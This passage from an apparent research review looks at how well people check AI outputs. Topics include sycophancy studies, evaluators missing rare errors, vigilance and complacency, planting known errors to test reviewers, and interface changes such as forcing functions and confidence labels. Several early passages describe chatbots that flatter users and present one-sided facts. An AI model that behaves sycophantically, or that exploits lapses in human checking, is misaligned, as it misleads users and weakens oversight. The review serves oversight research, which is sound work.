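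People in a personal conflict usually believe they were right and also want to have been right, so the live experiment cannot separate the effect of belief from that of desire. A companion experiment helps a little by asking 804 people to read about a stranger's conflict, imagine themselves in that person's place and then read one AI reply. Those who read the agreeing reply also rated it 9% higher than others rated the critical one, so the preference does not depend on having a real dispute. However, both experiments compared approval with outright criticism, and people may have rated the critical replies lower simply because they find criticism unpleasant.

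In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 participants discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model, including an ordinary chatbot for comparison. People trusted the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26 on a five-point scale), and found it less respectful and less satisfying. Making the chatbot more agreeable than usual brought no clear gain, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time in separate tests.

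The accuracy-first version resisted false claims much better in another test, but participants never saw that test, and policy questions have no established correct answer. Participants were therefore not choosing a more pleasant false answer over a true one. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, so they can't say which change people disliked.

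In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people also saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. This may not be motivated reasoning, since someone who is fairly sure of a fact has a reason to doubt any source that denies it, whether or not they like the fact. The same research found that people enjoyed the agreeing chatbots because of the validation, but that their attitudes hardened because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), several participants said that constant agreement made a chatbot less credible, though agreement in a neutral tone could pass for a genuine endorsement.

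One-sided facts can mislead even a person who weighs evidence perfectly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot was more likely to raise considerations that favoured the option the user already leaned towards. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that a rational person given examples chosen to fit their theory becomes surer of it without getting closer to the truth. In the accompanying experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. The rule was that every number was even, but someone who suspected multiples of four and saw 4, 8 and 12 would have no reason to doubt that theory. Of the people who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. An evaluator who checks an answer by asking a chatbot about it could go wrong in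 the same way.

### How to separate bias from good judgement

A researcher can test for bias by changing something that does not affect whether the answer is true. An unbiased evaluator's verdicts should then stay the same on average.

A researcher could test whether wanting a claim to be true makes people more likely to accept it by randomly giving them a stake in the answer. Half would win £5 if the claim turned out to be true and half if it turned out to be false, and everyone would also earn money for an accurate verdict. If the first group accepted the claim more often, hope would be the only systematic explanation, because both groups would have the same knowledge and evidence. Cheng and colleagues could not do this with real conflicts because everyone already had a stake.

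To test whether people are attached to their first answers, researchers could have half the participants write down an answer before seeing the AI's and show the other half the AI's answer straight away. Writing an answer down adds no evidence, so it gives the first group no reason to stick to their opinions more than the second. Recchia et al. and Rahman et al. collected first answers from everyone, so their studies have no group for this comparison.

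Trust in the model is harder to test, because a model's track record is evidence. The researcher could show the same answer with different track records, say 60% and 90% correct, and compare the change in people's confidence with the change the formula gives. The researcher could also vary the timing, showing some people the AI's answer before they research a question and others only afterwards. Both groups would have the answer and the same chance to search before their final verdict. If those who saw it first accepted more wrong answers, the early answer probably distorted their search or their reading of what they found.

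These tests need many wrong answers on varied questions, as well as right ones, and a measure of how well similar people do on each question without AI. Recchia and colleagues included a group without AI, but it had only ten people, and the study used only 12 wrong AI answers, so they could estimate only roughly how much GPT-4's errors misled the other participants.

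## Do evaluators stop looking when errors are rare?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In visual search experiments, this happens mostly because people demand more evidence before reporting a target, not because they become worse at recognising one. Evaluators of an AI that is usually right are also looking for something rare, and they have less to gain from checking. Few studies have tested how the rarity of errors affects evaluators, and many experiments on AI advice use an AI that is often wrong.

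### When does checking pay?

Suppose that a share *p* of outputs is wrong and an evaluator earns *B* for each correct verdict. An evaluator who accepts everything earns *B* on every good output. Checking earns them an extra *B* for each error they catch, which happens with chance *d*, but costs them *B* for each good output they wrongly reject, which happens with chance *f*. Checking therefore beats accepting everything only if

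*B*(*pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*) > cost of checking

Suppose *d* = 0.7, *f* = 0.05 and *B* = $1. When half the outputs are wrong, checking is worth 32.5 cents per output (0.35 − 0.025). When a tenth are wrong, it is worth 2.5 cents (0.07 − 0.045). An evaluator who values their time at $15 an hour would break even on a check that takes 78 seconds in the first case and six seconds in the second. If fewer than about 6.7% of outputs are wrong, checking lowers the evaluator's earnings even when it takes no time, because the good outputs they wrongly reject outnumber the errors they catch.

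The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but an employer may consider missing a dangerous error far worse than rejecting a good answer. If catching an error were worth $10 to the employer and a tenth of outputs were wrong, checking would be worth 65.5 cents per output. Paying evaluators the same amount for every correct verdict can therefore lead them to stop checking when the employer still needs them to.

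### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The number of missed targets still fell, from 3.5 per hundred images to 0.3. A high miss rate can therefore leave few errors in total, but even a few matter if each one does serious harm.

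A mobile game about airport security gave similar results on a much larger scale. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a particular kind of error can be easy to miss because it is rare, even if errors in general are common.

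*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not clearly differ. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies found the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

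Raising the threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. According to signal detection theory, to get the most correct verdicts, an evaluator should reject an output only if the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a good one, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong. That ratio is 1 when half the outputs are wrong, 9 when 10% are and 99 when 1% are. The table applies this rule to an evaluator with the same sensitivity as in the example above (about 2.2), assuming, as the theory usually does, that the evidence is normally distributed.

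| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected | Value of checking at $1 a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% | 36 cents |
| 10% | 53% | 1.8% | 3.7 cents |
| 1% | 15% | 0.07% | Under 0.1 cents |

This ideal evaluator is equally skilled and attentive in every row, but catches 86% of errors in one row and 15% in another. Real people may not shift as much, but the calculation shows that a low catch rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

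Inattention seems to matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a coloured T among Ls, which was present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four searches, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. It can't explain the whole effect, because people whose minds wandered took longer to decide that a target was absent, whereas people searching for rare targets decided faster. The researchers also didn't control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

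### Long watches and reliable machines

Attention can also decline with time, even when targets stay equally common. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a break or feedback on performance reduced or prevented the decline, but urging people to pay attention did not help.

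Psychologists still disagree about whether this decline is a change in the threshold or a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, the evidence suggested that people nearly always became more reluctant to report a signal but lost sensitivity mainly when signals came quickly and had to be compared from memory. A 1995 review of 42 studies found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks. Klein and Feltmate note two recent challenges to that conclusion: false alarms are very rare in many of these studies, and people may stop attending for part of the session.

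Rare false alarms make it hard to tell a changed threshold from a drop in sensitivity, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. For example, suppose detection falls from 80% to 60% and false alarms start at 1%. If only the threshold had changed, false alarms should fall to about 0.2%. In a test with 100 harmless items, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 1 to about 0.2, a difference too small to see. A researcher who recorded one false alarm both times would conclude that sensitivity had fallen.

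Showing people their accuracy can reduce the decline without extra rest. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), 595 students spent nine minutes spotting zeros among briefly flashed letters. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block among students who had only short pauses between blocks, but by 0.03 among those who also saw their accuracy during the pauses.

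Evaluators of text are probably less vulnerable to this decline. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas screening images stay in view until the reader moves on. A chatbot's answer also stays in view. People supervising AI agents may be more like Mackworth's observers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe agents that produce information faster than people can review it, and some of that information changes or disappears.

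Reliable automation creates a separate problem, which psychologists call complacency. People monitor a machine less often than they should, so they miss its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working without it. In the model of effort and skill, complacency lowers *c*, the chance that an evaluator checks at all. The evaluator's threshold and sensitivity may stay the same on the outputs they do check. But over a whole session, skipped checks can look like a change in both, because someone who isn't looking reports neither real errors nor false ones.

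People may monitor a machine less because they trust it or because they are bored. The evidence on boredom is mixed. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with 16 people, mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Security analysts and code reviewers

In a trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) paid 167 security analysts to sort 25 reported emails into malicious and not malicious. Some analysts saw verdicts from Microsoft's AI agent and learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added errors by changing some of its verdicts and explanations. The table covers emails the agent had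 called not malicious.

| | Analysts without AI | Analysts who saw the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails missed | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless emails wrongly flagged | 35% | 14% |

Analysts who saw the verdicts missed far more malicious emails than those without AI but raised far fewer false alarms. These averages imply a sensitivity of about 1.2, compared with 1.3 without AI, so most of the change was in the threshold for calling an email malicious. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, 54% of analysts who saw the verdict agreed, and 48% of those without AI made the same mistake, which was not a significant difference. The lower stated accuracy of those verdicts may have kept analysts alert, but the two kinds of error also differ in other ways.

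The pay rules made it reasonable to trust the agent. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. Of the 20 emails that the agent called not malicious, 19 were harmless, so accepting every verdict would have earned 19 points. At the rates in the table, analysts who saw the verdicts would average about 18.5 points and those without AI about 15.7. Pay also depended on speed, which gave analysts another reason to accept the verdicts. Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent considers harmless. That makes sense if the four-to-one scoring reflects the real costs, but a missed attack can cost a company far more than four false alarms.

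The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the stated accuracy, because every analyst who saw the verdicts received the same figures. These analysts also saw the emails called malicious before the others, which may have made them less suspicious of the rest.

Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

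Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to the agents' code and inspected it less. They take the drop in comments as evidence, especially because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code could also explain both changes. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. The median time reviewers took to respond after submission also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time the code spent waiting for a reviewer.

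### Planting errors

An employer can make errors less rare by planting some. Many airports use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns, bombs or knives into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats hardly ever appear. Supervisors also use the results to decide who needs more training.

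Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students searching for letters. Targets appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all had a target, and gave feedback after each one, students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In a later eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. The final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

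The improvement did not spread to other targets. When students searched for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. The eye-tracking experiment suggests why. Students tended to look first at shapes that resembled the more common planted target, which made up 80% of those planted. If evaluators behave similarly, planting false dates in AI answers would help them catch false dates but not faulty reasoning. The attention checks common in crowd work, such as the mismatched answers in Hosking and colleagues' study, can identify people who aren't reading, but they may do little to help evaluators catch subtle errors, because an answer to the wrong question looks nothing like a plausible mistake.

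Planted errors also have drawbacks. Becker and colleagues added displays that raised the overall share with a target from 10% to 25%. If only one AI output in a hundred were wrong, an employer would have to add 32 planted errors to every hundred real outputs to reach 25%, giving evaluators about a third more work. Evaluators may also reject more good outputs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase and concluded that sensitivity had improved. However, their false alarm rates were only around 1–2%, so a small change in threshold would have been hard to detect.

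An alternative to adding test cases to the workload is to have two people read each scan. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over using two readers, although two readers cost more than one.

Feedback helps only if it is selective. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people got feedback after every item, probably because the feedback repeatedly confirmed that nothing was there. An employer who told evaluators the result of every check would remind them how rarely checking had mattered. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids this, but it works partly by leading people to overestimate how often the AI is wrong.

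Researchers have so far planted errors in AI outputs mainly to measure how well reviewers catch them. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI's scores for teaching videos, with planted errors in about a quarter of the scores. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, and caught more errors when the score was further off (29% for a gap of two points and 55% for four). At those rates, and with missed errors and mistaken objections counted equally, checking would do more good than harm only if more than about 18.5% of scores were wrong. Objecting also rarely led experts to change their own ratings, which they did in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

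Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work to see whether overseers catch them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the share of planted errors caught and the time each reviewer spends. When the workload is too high, it recommends slowing the agents down or adding reviewers. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people, which would help keep them in practice. Neither work reports a trial of these measures.

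### Experiments with too many errors

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. Xu and colleagues tested AI assistance on 122 questions that the AI had answered with low confidence, 76 of them incorrectly. The miss rates from these experiments may not apply to people evaluating a model that is wrong once in a hundred answers. The search experiments suggest that those people would miss a larger share of the errors.

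The size of the increase depends on whether evaluators know that errors are rare. In several of the search and classification tasks that Caruso and colleagues discuss, rarity had little effect without feedback, and in some it had the opposite effect because people began to count borderline cases as targets. Many evaluators never learn which of their verdicts were wrong, so they might keep a lower threshold for flagging errors than the airport and X-ray research implies. But they can also learn from a model's reputation that errors are rare, much as Bono's analysts did from the stated 95% accuracy.

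Paying evaluators a bonus for correct verdicts gives them little reason to check a model that is rarely wrong. A larger reward for each error caught might work better, provided they also lost money for rejecting good outputs.

AISI's open questions include how to sustain evaluators' attention when nearly every output is fine. A study could give several groups the same wrong outputs, mixed with different numbers of good ones, and record both their verdicts and their checks. This would be expensive because evaluators would have to judge many outputs to produce enough verdicts on rare errors. If 100 evaluators each judged 200 outputs, they would produce 10,000 verdicts on errors with half the outputs wrong, but only 200 with 1% wrong.

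## Which changes to the task or the screen improve checking?

People catch more of an AI's errors when they have to think before they see or accept its answer. In the best-known experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who had to think first answered correctly more than three times as often as people who saw its answer at once, but overall accuracy was almost the same. Showing the AI's confidence has done little to improve people's judgments, general warnings have had weak and mixed effects, and redesigned rating forms have barely been tested.

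An intervention can make people feel more critical, check more often or judge more accurately, and any of these can improve without the others. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to chatbots that advise customers, patients and employees. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). For example, a customer may doubt what a chatbot says about refunds, look up the policy, misread it and follow the chatbot anyway.

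All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance. Six also examined verification, two examined scepticism, and none examined all three. When an intervention fails to change people's decisions, researchers therefore rarely know whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it without checking, or checked it and missed the error.

### Thinking before accepting an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision, such as a checklist or pause that a doctor uses before making a diagnosis. The assumption is that people rely on a general view of how competent an AI is instead of examining each answer. If they have to form their own judgment first, they should be more likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

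Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 crowd workers. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested substitutes and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate. For instance, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing a vegetable. Participants could catch the mistake by looking at the photograph.

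Two of the designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The other three each used a forcing function, which required participants to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
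| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, the forcing functions restored nearly half of the accuracy that people lost because of its error, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right on about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion at once, and on about 67% with a forcing function. The forcing functions therefore seem to have prevented almost as many correct answers as they added. The three versions did not differ clearly, so the experiment can't show whether waiting works better than answering first.

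Buçinca and colleagues measured people's decisions and feelings, but not how closely they looked at the photographs. Participants found the forcing functions more complex than the simpler designs. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to choose between designs.

In the same study, forcing functions gave more help to people who enjoy demanding mental work on the complete task, which included choosing the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, success rose from 2% to 11% among these people, but only from 3% to 6% among the others. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The forcing functions seem to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but to have helped those who enjoy demanding mental work more with finding a better answer.

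### Questions about an AI's plan

In a longer task, an evaluator may have to judge the AI's whole approach. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review five AI-written plans and the draft based on each. The tasks included analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a deliberate error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

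Participants first rated whether the plan and draft were ready to use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Finally, everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers used this feedback to decide whether each person had noticed the error or wrongly faulted good work.

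People who answered the assumptions question accepted the fewest faulty drafts and wrongly rejected the fewest good ones. But they did significantly better than only one group, the one given the what-if question, and not significantly better than the control group. These comparisons therefore don't establish that the assumptions question was better than asking nothing, although Ghosh and colleagues call it the most effective.

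An appendix seems to contradict the raw results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it gives an accuracy of 33% for the group asked the assumptions question and 52% for the control group. These figures are probably error rates, because they put the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results, and the same analysis gives higher accuracy on faulty drafts, where raw accuracy was lower. If so, accuracy was 67% with the assumptions question and 48% in the control group. That would be a large improvement, but the appendix also reports no significant difference when these two groups are compared directly.

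Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to what worked. They rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, although answering both did not clearly reduce acceptance of faulty drafts. The four groups also gave similar ratings of how much the process made them think critically.

Separate interviews with 12 people suggest how such questions might work. Both questions often led people back to source material they had skipped or barely read. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they returned to the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information the source material didn't contain. The main experiment measured verdicts but did not report how often people reopened the source, so it can't show whether more checking caused any improvement.

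### Explanations and confidence labels

An explanation can help people find an error if it gives them something to test. In the maze experiment, people could see where the AI's proposed route went through a wall. But people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and noticeable inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, showing people quotations was likewise safer than showing them an AI's reasoning and verdict.

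The meal experiment can't show how much harm explanations do by themselves, because every suggestion came with one. One design also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but people did no better with it than with the explanation alone.

People disagree about what an AI's confidence means, which is one difficulty with showing it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who regularly used AI. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

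The researchers then showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day, calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, or gave 500 mg instead of 100 mg as the starting dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots also had a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources.

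Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, yet their average accuracy rating was 3.78 out of 5 for right answers and 3.63 for wrong ones. At those averages, a person who saw a right answer would give a higher rating than a person who saw a wrong one only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ratings did not differ reliably between any two displays.

That comparison combined high-confidence labels with low-confidence ones, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Participants also couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the icons could serve only as a sign of credibility. The experiment measured impressions rather than checking, and nobody had to act on the answer. Still, the ratings contrast with Warren and colleagues' separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, in which 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate an AI's accuracy.

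### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A single confidence score doesn't show where an answer might be wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared such a score with more detailed displays and recorded participants' actions as well as their decisions. The 192 participants each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was right on four and wrong on four. They could open links in the AI's answers or search the web.

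A control group saw only the answer. A second group saw a bar showing the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with an uncertainty score for each. The fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker where the AI's choice of word was less certain.

| Display | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
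| None | 52% | 83% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 55% | 77% | 62% |
| Diagram of the arguments | 52% | 82% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 57% | 89% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words made people more likely to agree with the AI, with no sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. The shading reflects how likely the AI was to choose each word, so a false claim can go unshaded if its wording was likely. People may have taken the lack of shading as a sign that a claim was correct.

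By contrast, people who saw the diagram opened fewer links than the control group (an average of 0.32 per question, compared with 0.56) and searched the web less often. They were also less confident in their final answers, but about as accurate as everyone else.

If checking had been catching many errors, a drop that large should have lowered their accuracy. Either the diagram helped them as much as the links and searches would have, or the checks were not helping much. The second explanation is plausible because the questions were hard. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right, the score expected from guessing.

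The displays might work better if the AI's uncertainty estimates were more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the estimates unchanged, including high confidence scores on wrong answers, because current models often produce such scores. The experiment is therefore a fair test of displays that developers could build now, but not of displays that use more accurate estimates.

### Two answers instead of one

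Showing people an alternative might discourage them from simply accepting the AI's first answer. When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to difficult questions, they adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI had been right and 61% when it had been wrong.

The 61% figure overstates how often people accepted an error. The researchers classed the AI as right or wrong by the most common of 20 answers it had given earlier, but the two suggestions came from a separate request, so one of them could be right even when the earlier answer was wrong. In these cases, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time. People therefore accepted a wrong suggestion on about 48% of these questions (78% of 61%).

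Those who rejected the suggestions did only slightly better, with 29% correct. On questions this hard, a person who realises an answer is wrong still has to find the right one.

Xu and colleagues also found that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Suggestions were most useful when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. They were least useful on tedious questions, where people could take a suggestion as a shortcut. The researchers did not report the 46 participants' searches, so these explanations come from comparing answers across questions rather than from watching people check.

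### Warnings and accuracy prompts

A general warning is easy to add, but it doesn't identify which answers to doubt. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students saw either the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes or no notice. The notice did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In other research, interventions about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

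Many people would also learn nothing new from such a notice. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month. Many participants in the medical experiment, including some in the control group, said they checked answers because they knew AI makes mistakes.

Warnings may work better when they describe where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions improved error detection and reliance in tasks from three fields. For example, a warning that a chatbot often invents the titles of academic works would give an evaluator a reason to look up a thesis title but not the rest of the answer. The benefit depends on knowing the system's weaknesses, which may change with each new model.

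*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared during a chat when software detected a possible problem in what the AI had just written. Users rated 70% of the warnings about possible hallucinations as helpful, and 80% of those about overconfidence. They said they verified important or questionable claims more often. But in most of the recorded conversations, users did not explicitly respond to the warning, and their direct scrutiny of the AI's answers did not rise significantly. They may have checked answers outside the chat, or overestimated how much their behaviour had changed.

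No published experiment appears to have given evaluators of AI outputs an accuracy prompt like those in the news research and measured whether their verdicts improved. All the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study received instructions that stressed accuracy, so the study can't show what difference the instructions made.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether an accuracy prompt improves checking. Evaluators would choose the better of two answers, and half of them would see the prompt first. Some pairs would set a well-written answer containing a known error against a plainer, correct one. In other pairs, the better-written answer would have to be correct, because otherwise a prompt that only made people suspicious of polished writing would look like a success.

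### What should the rating form ask?

Evaluators who give a single overall score can base it on their general impression. Asking about a particular kind of error should draw their attention to it, but won't help if they can't recognise it. Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, even though the form included a direct question about factual errors.

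Another option is to split the work into smaller judgements. Xu and colleagues had an AI divide each question into about nine parts. The 59 participants answered the parts the AI was unsure about, and the AI combined everything into a final answer. When the AI's original answer had been wrong, this method was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for people working alone. When the AI had been right, the method was right 35.8% of the time, compared with 43.5% for people working alone. Both differences may be due to chance.

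Splitting the question seemed to help with web searches and long stories, but it failed on all 17 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The majority vote of people working alone had been right on nine of them. The AI had split each question into parts about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none of the parts covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

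A form that asks about individual claims could fail in a similar way. Every sentence in an answer about a medicine might be true while the answer leaves out a dangerous interaction. An evaluator who marked each sentence could not report the omission unless the form also asked about the whole answer.

Checking may also depend on whether people see an AI's score before giving their own. Some organisations have an AI score each output and ask a person to correct the score. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that this encourages people to approve whatever score they see, and cites a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. Having people score the output first avoids this problem, but they must then apply a complicated standard to a long answer without help. They may also change the standard as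 they go, because they only think of some faults after seeing an example.

The article's alternative is for experts to list the facts a good answer must contain and for an AI to check each answer for them. Experts would then spend their time deciding what matters instead of reading hundreds of similar replies. The article includes no measurements of how well this method works, and a list of required facts would not by itself catch false statements elsewhere in an answer.

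Requiring evaluators to give a source for each verdict would make it harder to skip a check, and an employer could inspect the sources afterwards. No one seems to have tested this requirement directly either. Evaluators could still cite a page that was irrelevant or that they had not understood. In the medical experiment, people who opened fewer links were no less accurate, so requiring sources might add work without improving verdicts on such hard questions.

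### How much time do these changes take?

More time should help when a time limit prevents people from checking at all. Wen and colleagues' readers did not have time to read the whole passage, so a longer limit would have let them read more of it. The time limit mattered much less in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, where people could check an answer in seconds if they thought to.

A compulsory wait differs from a longer time limit because people can spend the wait doing nothing. Warren and colleagues' participants had to spend 30 seconds with the screenshot and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, though there was no comparison group without a wait. In the meal experiment, people waited before they saw the AI's suggestion. They could look at the photograph but had no suggestion to copy, which gave them more reason to work out an answer.

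The table compares the changes for which researchers reported verdicts or accuracy ratings. The result without the change comes before the arrow, and the result with it comes after.

| Change | Task | People | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing function added to an explanation | Finding carbohydrate in meals | 199 | Correct: 8% → 27% | Correct: about 72% → 67% | 30 seconds for the wait; others not reported |
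| Question about assumptions | Reviewing AI plans and drafts | 214 in four groups | Fewer faulty drafts accepted, but not significantly | Fewer good drafts rejected, but not significantly | Not reported |
| Confidence or source labels | Rating one chatbot answer | 5,151 | No reliable difference between displays, right and wrong answers combined | Same result | Not reported |
| Uncertainty bar | Medical questions | 192 in four groups | Accepted: 52% → 55% | Accepted: 83% → 77% | No significant change |
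| Diagram of arguments | Medical questions | Same 192 | Accepted: 52% → 52% | Accepted: 83% → 82% | No significant change |
| Shaded words | Medical questions | Same 192 | Accepted: 52% → 57% | Accepted: 83% → 89% | No significant change |
| Two suggested answers | Questions the AI found hard | 46 with suggestions | Correct: 19% → 25% | Correct: 44% → 61% | Not reported |
| Question split into parts | Questions the AI found hard | 59 with split questions | Correct: 19% → 21% | Correct: 44% → 36% | Not reported |

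The missing times make it hard to judge value for money, but we can make a rough estimate for the 30-second wait. It would add 50 minutes to 100 meals, or about $8.30 at the $10 an hour that Buçinca and colleagues paid. If the wait worked as well as the three forcing functions did on average, people would identify the right ingredient in about five more of the 25 meals the AI got wrong, but in about four fewer of the 75 it got right. The wait would be worth paying for only if accepting one of the AI's errors did much more harm than rejecting one of its correct answers.

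## Can willing evaluators judge work beyond their own knowledge?

Evaluators with enough time and motivation can sometimes judge answers they could not have produced themselves, mainly when someone shows them the relevant evidence. In one experiment, people judged answers about stories they had never read and were right 88% of the time, because two opposing debaters showed them verified quotations. Much less is known about whether evaluators can judge work they could not follow even with all the evidence.

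### Sandwiching

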